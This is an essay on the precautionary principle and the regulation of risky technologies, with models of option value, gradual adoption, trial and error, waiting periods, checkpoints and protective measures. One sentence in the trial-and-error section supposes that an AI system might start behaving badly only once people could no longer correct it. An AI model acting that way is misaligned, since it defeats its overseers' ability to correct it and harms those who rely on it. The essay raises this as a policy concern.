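The precautionary principle is a family of rules about acting before a danger is certain. Governments adopted a weak version in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures, but they can still decide that a measure costs too much.

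In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others agreed on a stronger version at a meeting convened by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. According to the statement in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. The threat need not be serious or irreversible, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof.

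In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) endorsed the weak version of the principle because no rational society waits for certainty before it acts. He rejected the strong version because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, long trials protect patients from bad medicines but deprive other patients of good ones, so the strong version would forbid both requiring the trials and skipping them.

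The same problem arose when American regulators proposed to cut the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The change would have cost more than $200 million a year and saved between five and about 110 lives. But the cost might have forced some small water companies to close, leaving their customers to dig wells that contained even more arsenic.

Sunstein thought people overlook such conflicts because they focus on one danger at a time. They also tend to mind losses more than missed gains and to assume that nature is harmless. As a result, a society can be very cautious about one risk and relaxed about a similar one. For example, Europe was stricter than the United States about hormones in beef but less strict about mad cow disease.

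The Wingspread statement partly addresses this objection by requiring people to examine every alternative, including no action. However, it provides no way to choose when every alternative could cause some harm.

Defenders of the principle can reply that it should apply only to irreversible or catastrophic harm. Sunstein himself later developed a version of this reply in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He proposed that when regulators know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. He also favoured special precautions against catastrophic worst cases.

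This narrower principle no longer forbids everything, because it ranks irreversible harms, such as extinction, above reversible ones, such as holding back a medicine that regulators can release next year. But delay can also do permanent harm. Patients can die while waiting for a medicine, and a country that loses a technological lead to a hostile rival may never regain it. Regulators therefore still have to compare the risks of acting with those of waiting.

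### What waiting is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made that comparison more precise in a 1974 paper about whether to develop wild land. People who leave an old forest standing this year can still cut it down next year, but they cannot undo cutting it down. If they expect to learn more about the forest's value, keeping the choice open is worth something, even to someone who does not mind taking risks.

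Suppose a new technology has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. It brings a benefit of 10 if safe and a loss of 50 if harmful, and nobody can withdraw it after release. Releasing it now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average.

Waiting cuts the benefit to 8, but if the technology is harmful, people find out with probability q and abandon it. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × (1 − q) × 50, which is 2.2 + 5q. This is more than 4, the value of immediate release, only if q is above 0.36. If q is lower, releasing the technology immediately is better, even though the possible loss is five times the benefit.

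The next table shows how far this result depends on the details.

| Change to the example | Value of release now | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2.2 + 5q | 0.36 |
| Waiting cuts the benefit only to 9 | 4 | 3.1 + 5q | 0.18 |
| Tests wrongly condemn one safe technology in ten | 4 | 1.5 + 5q | 0.50 |
| People act on only half of the warnings | 4 | 2.2 + 2.5q | 0.72 |
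| People can undo most of the harm, so the loss is only 5 | 8.5 | 6.7 + 0.5q | Never |

The last row shows why Arrow and Fisher stressed irreversibility. If people can undo most of the damage, they are better off releasing the technology and correcting it.

A larger possible loss does not necessarily make waiting more attractive. If the loss is 500 instead of 50, releasing the technology now is worth −41, so nobody should release it now. But waiting is better than abandoning the technology only if q is above about 0.86. Justifying a release when the possible loss is that large requires very good evidence, so a delay that produces weak evidence does not help.

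Delay may do little good against an unknown danger, because the probability q that it reveals the danger may be close to zero, as it probably was for CFCs in 1930. It was much higher for leaded petrol, because the longer study that the 1926 committee wanted had a good chance of detecting the poisoning.

Warnings also matter, because the option to stop is useless if nobody can exercise it. *Radical Optionality* therefore recommends building the capacity to govern AI now, before anyone knows which rules are necessary.

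Delay can also help without any discovery, if people use it to make the technology safer. Amodei argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers build their systems, and he objects to treating it as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. In the example, if safety work during the wait cuts the chance of harm from 10 percent to below about 7 percent, waiting is better than releasing the technology now even when q is zero. But precautions may miss a danger that nobody has identified.

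### Adopting a technology gradually

Society can also adopt a technology gradually. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses.

In their model, each sector of the economy uses either the old technology or the new one. If the new one is dangerous, a disaster strikes at a random time and damages every sector using the new technology. Some of those sectors can switch back to the old technology, but others can't.

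Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. In the paper's numerical example, the technology starts with a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. By the paper's formula, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and about 3 percent after 40.

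A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain at that moment exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. The expected loss is the chance that a disaster strikes, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times everything the sector would then lose. In the example, half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck, and the damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. The sectors with the least potential damage switch first.

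The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. The table below shows the share of sectors that should have switched, according to the paper's formula, if the new technology improves by 2.6 or 3.8 percent a year.

| Years without a disaster | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
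| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Society should adopt the technology very slowly for decades and then speed up. More surprisingly, it should eventually be slower to adopt a technology that improves faster. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a disaster with a fast-improving technology does more harm. The other is that most of its benefits lie in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses little of them.

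Left alone, firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. In one of the paper's examples, a firm counts only the square root of the damage in its sector, so it treats damage of four times its output as if it were twice its output. With the slower-improving technology, firms in about 92 percent of sectors would switch within 30 years, when only 29 percent should. They may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would then adopt it early.

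The argument for going slowly depends mainly on the assumption that society can learn about the danger without exposing itself to it. In the model, a disaster arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. With the numbers above, if the technology is dangerous, nine years of waiting would have about a 36 percent chance of revealing it, which is just enough to justify waiting in the earlier example. The authors think the assumption is reasonable because people can recognise many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread. But waiting reveals nothing about a danger that appears only in wide use, as the damage from CFCs did. The authors accept that early use could help people learn or could increase the danger, and they leave both possibilities for later work.

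The model also assumes that a danger is as likely to appear this year as next, which is why a year without harm is reassuring. If a technology becomes dangerous only once its abilities pass some level, years of safety below that level are much weaker evidence of what happens above it.

For delay to be useful, the damage must also be large and hard to reverse. If every sector could switch back, each should adopt the new technology as soon as it becomes more productive than the old one. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption instead of slower.

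In the model, the new technology keeps improving whether or not anyone adopts it, so the model supports slower adoption but does not directly support slowing research. A company that adopted the technology slowly could still build increasingly capable systems in its own laboratories.

### Trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people learn about danger mainly by trying things. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear and recover from them. He thought anticipation worked well for likely dangers that people understand. For other dangers, he preferred resilience, because nobody can guard against everything, and money spent on imagined dangers is not available when a real one appears.

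Wildavsky therefore opposed rules that forbid a trial until someone has shown that it will cause no errors. He argued that without trials, people never discover which errors are possible, and they also lose the safety that new things bring. One of his examples was jogging, which makes a heart attack slightly more likely during the run but less likely over a lifetime.

The first jet airliner, the British Comet, shows how trial and error can find a danger that careful engineers have missed. It began carrying passengers in May 1952. In January 1954, a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its fleet while engineers looked for the cause. They suspected a fire, so they modified the aircraft to guard against fire and several other possible faults, and flights resumed in March. Two weeks later, another Comet broke up, killing 21.

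Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the metal split near the corner of an opening in the cabin. Repeated pressure had weakened it much sooner than the designers had calculated. Manufacturers around the world learned from this and built stronger aircraft.

The ten-week pause after the first crash had not helped, because nobody had yet looked in the right place. Without the crashes, the tank test might not have happened until much later. This supports Wildavsky, but 56 people died before the lesson was learned, and people could learn it only because each failure destroyed a single aircraft.

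The value of a trial depends on whether the harm can be contained. Suppose that, in the earlier example, one percent of users try the technology first, and that this trial takes as long as waiting did and detects a harmful technology 90 percent of the time. If the harm stays among the participants, a harmful technology causes a loss of only 0.5 during the trial. The plan is then worth about 6.7, compared with 4 for releasing the technology to everyone now. But if the harm can spread from a single user to the whole world, as an engineered virus might, the trial itself can cause the full loss of 50. The plan is then worth only 2.2, less than an immediate release, because the trial takes time without preventing any harm.

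A supporter of Wildavsky could reply that great disasters often follow smaller ones of the same kind, so people can learn from the small ones. The attack on Hugging Face was arguably a warning of this kind. But people can learn this way only if small failures come first and resemble the large one. An AI system might start behaving badly only once people could no longer correct it. In that case, neither trial and error nor waiting for a failure would give any warning.

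### A fixed waiting period

The simplest way to build delay into a race is to make everyone wait for a set time, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed. A set wait requires no list of dangers, but it assumes that the danger will become apparent within the period, or that somebody will look for it and recognise it. The grounding of the Comets shows how that assumption can fail.

A fixed waiting period ends on schedule even if no one has learned anything. A developer therefore has little reason to search hard for faults, especially if finding one would prolong the delay, and has a reason to spend the time preparing its next product.

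Competition weakens the rule further if it does not bind every rival. Suppose waiting has a 60 percent chance of revealing the harm if the technology is harmful, which makes waiting worth 5.2 in the earlier example. If a rival releases the same technology first, the developer gains nothing if it is safe but still loses 50 if it is harmful. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the chance of a rival going first is below about 12 percent. Even if waiting were certain to reveal any harm, that chance would have to be below about 26 percent.

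Acemoglu and Lensman examined a more selective rule, which they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors where the technology could do little damage may use it freely, while the most dangerous ones must wait until a set date. In their model, some rule of this kind always improves on leaving firms alone. It could also let people learn from the safer uses, although the model does not include that benefit. But regulators must know roughly which uses are the most dangerous, so the rule suits a danger they can estimate for each sector, even if they cannot describe it exactly.

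### A checkpoint that demands evidence

At a checkpoint, a developer cannot proceed until it has shown that its technology is safe enough. This requirement gives the developer a reason to look for evidence, and the delay can end early if the evidence is good.

The sedative thalidomide shows the difference between a fixed waiting period and a requirement for evidence. In September 1960, an American company asked the Food and Drug Administration for permission to sell it. Under the law of the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, the official in charge of the application, thought the evidence of safety was poor and repeatedly asked for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. At first she was not looking for birth defects, the drug's worst effect. She read that it might damage patients' nerves, and in May 1961 she also asked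 whether it was safe in pregnancy.

In November 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia connected thalidomide with severe birth defects. It had harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States, where the company had only given out samples. A fixed wait of 60 days would have let the drug go on sale there a year before anyone discovered the danger.

Kelsey's caution protected people from a danger she could not have described at the start. But the danger emerged during the delay only because people in other countries were already taking the drug. If a technology can do worldwide damage, a country cannot stay safe by waiting to see what happens elsewhere.

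A checkpoint also depends on somebody knowing what evidence would show that a technology is safe. Officials who test only for a list of known dangers can approve a technology with a fault that nobody thought of. But if they demand proof that no unknown danger exists, nothing can ever pass, and Sunstein's objection to the Wingspread rule applies. He suggested matching the response to the strength of the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence a legal limit.

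Competitors have reasons to do as little as they can to satisfy the examiner. They may design their products around the tests, hide awkward results or move to a country with easier rules. A developer may also press officials to approve its product because a rival's is already on sale.

The economist Joshua Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, found that penalties after harm, particularly making firms pay for the damage, often work better than restrictions in advance. Firms that expect to pay have a reason to search for dangers that regulators have missed. But the threat of a lawsuit deters a firm much less if the damage would exceed everything the firm owns, and it doesn't deter the firm at all if nobody would survive to sue.

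### Protection first

Developing protective technologies before dangerous ones can help even if nobody discovers in time that a technology is harmful. Suppose people in the earlier example learn nothing while they wait, but use the time to build protections. Waiting is still better than releasing the technology now if the protections cut the loss from 50 to below 32.

Protection against an unknown danger has to be general. A vaccine stops one disease or a few related ones, while spare hospital beds and stored food help in many kinds of emergency. In June 2017, destructive software wiped computers throughout the shipping company Maersk and destroyed all but one copy of the data that controlled access to its network. The remaining copy, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had disconnected it. This accident shows why an offline backup is useful whatever destroys the originals.

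People must also be able to tell which technologies are protective. Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. He suggested the balls might have different textures, so that people could guess a ball's colour before drawing it. Developing protective technologies first depends on such clues. If the clues are misleading, a government may fund a dangerous technology or delay the remedy for one. For example, research on dangerous germs may be necessary to design vaccines against them.

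Competition reduces spending on protection, because a company pays the whole cost of a general safeguard while its rivals share the benefit. Governments can fund these safeguards themselves, as they do with much of medical research. Safer technology can also lead developers to go faster, as Gan's model predicts, which offsets part of the gain in safety.

But protection, unlike waiting periods and checkpoints, does not require rivals to agree to it. A country with offline backups and large stores of food is better prepared for a disaster, even one caused by a foreign company that ignored every rule. However, the protection must be ready before the disaster, and a faster race leaves less time to build it.
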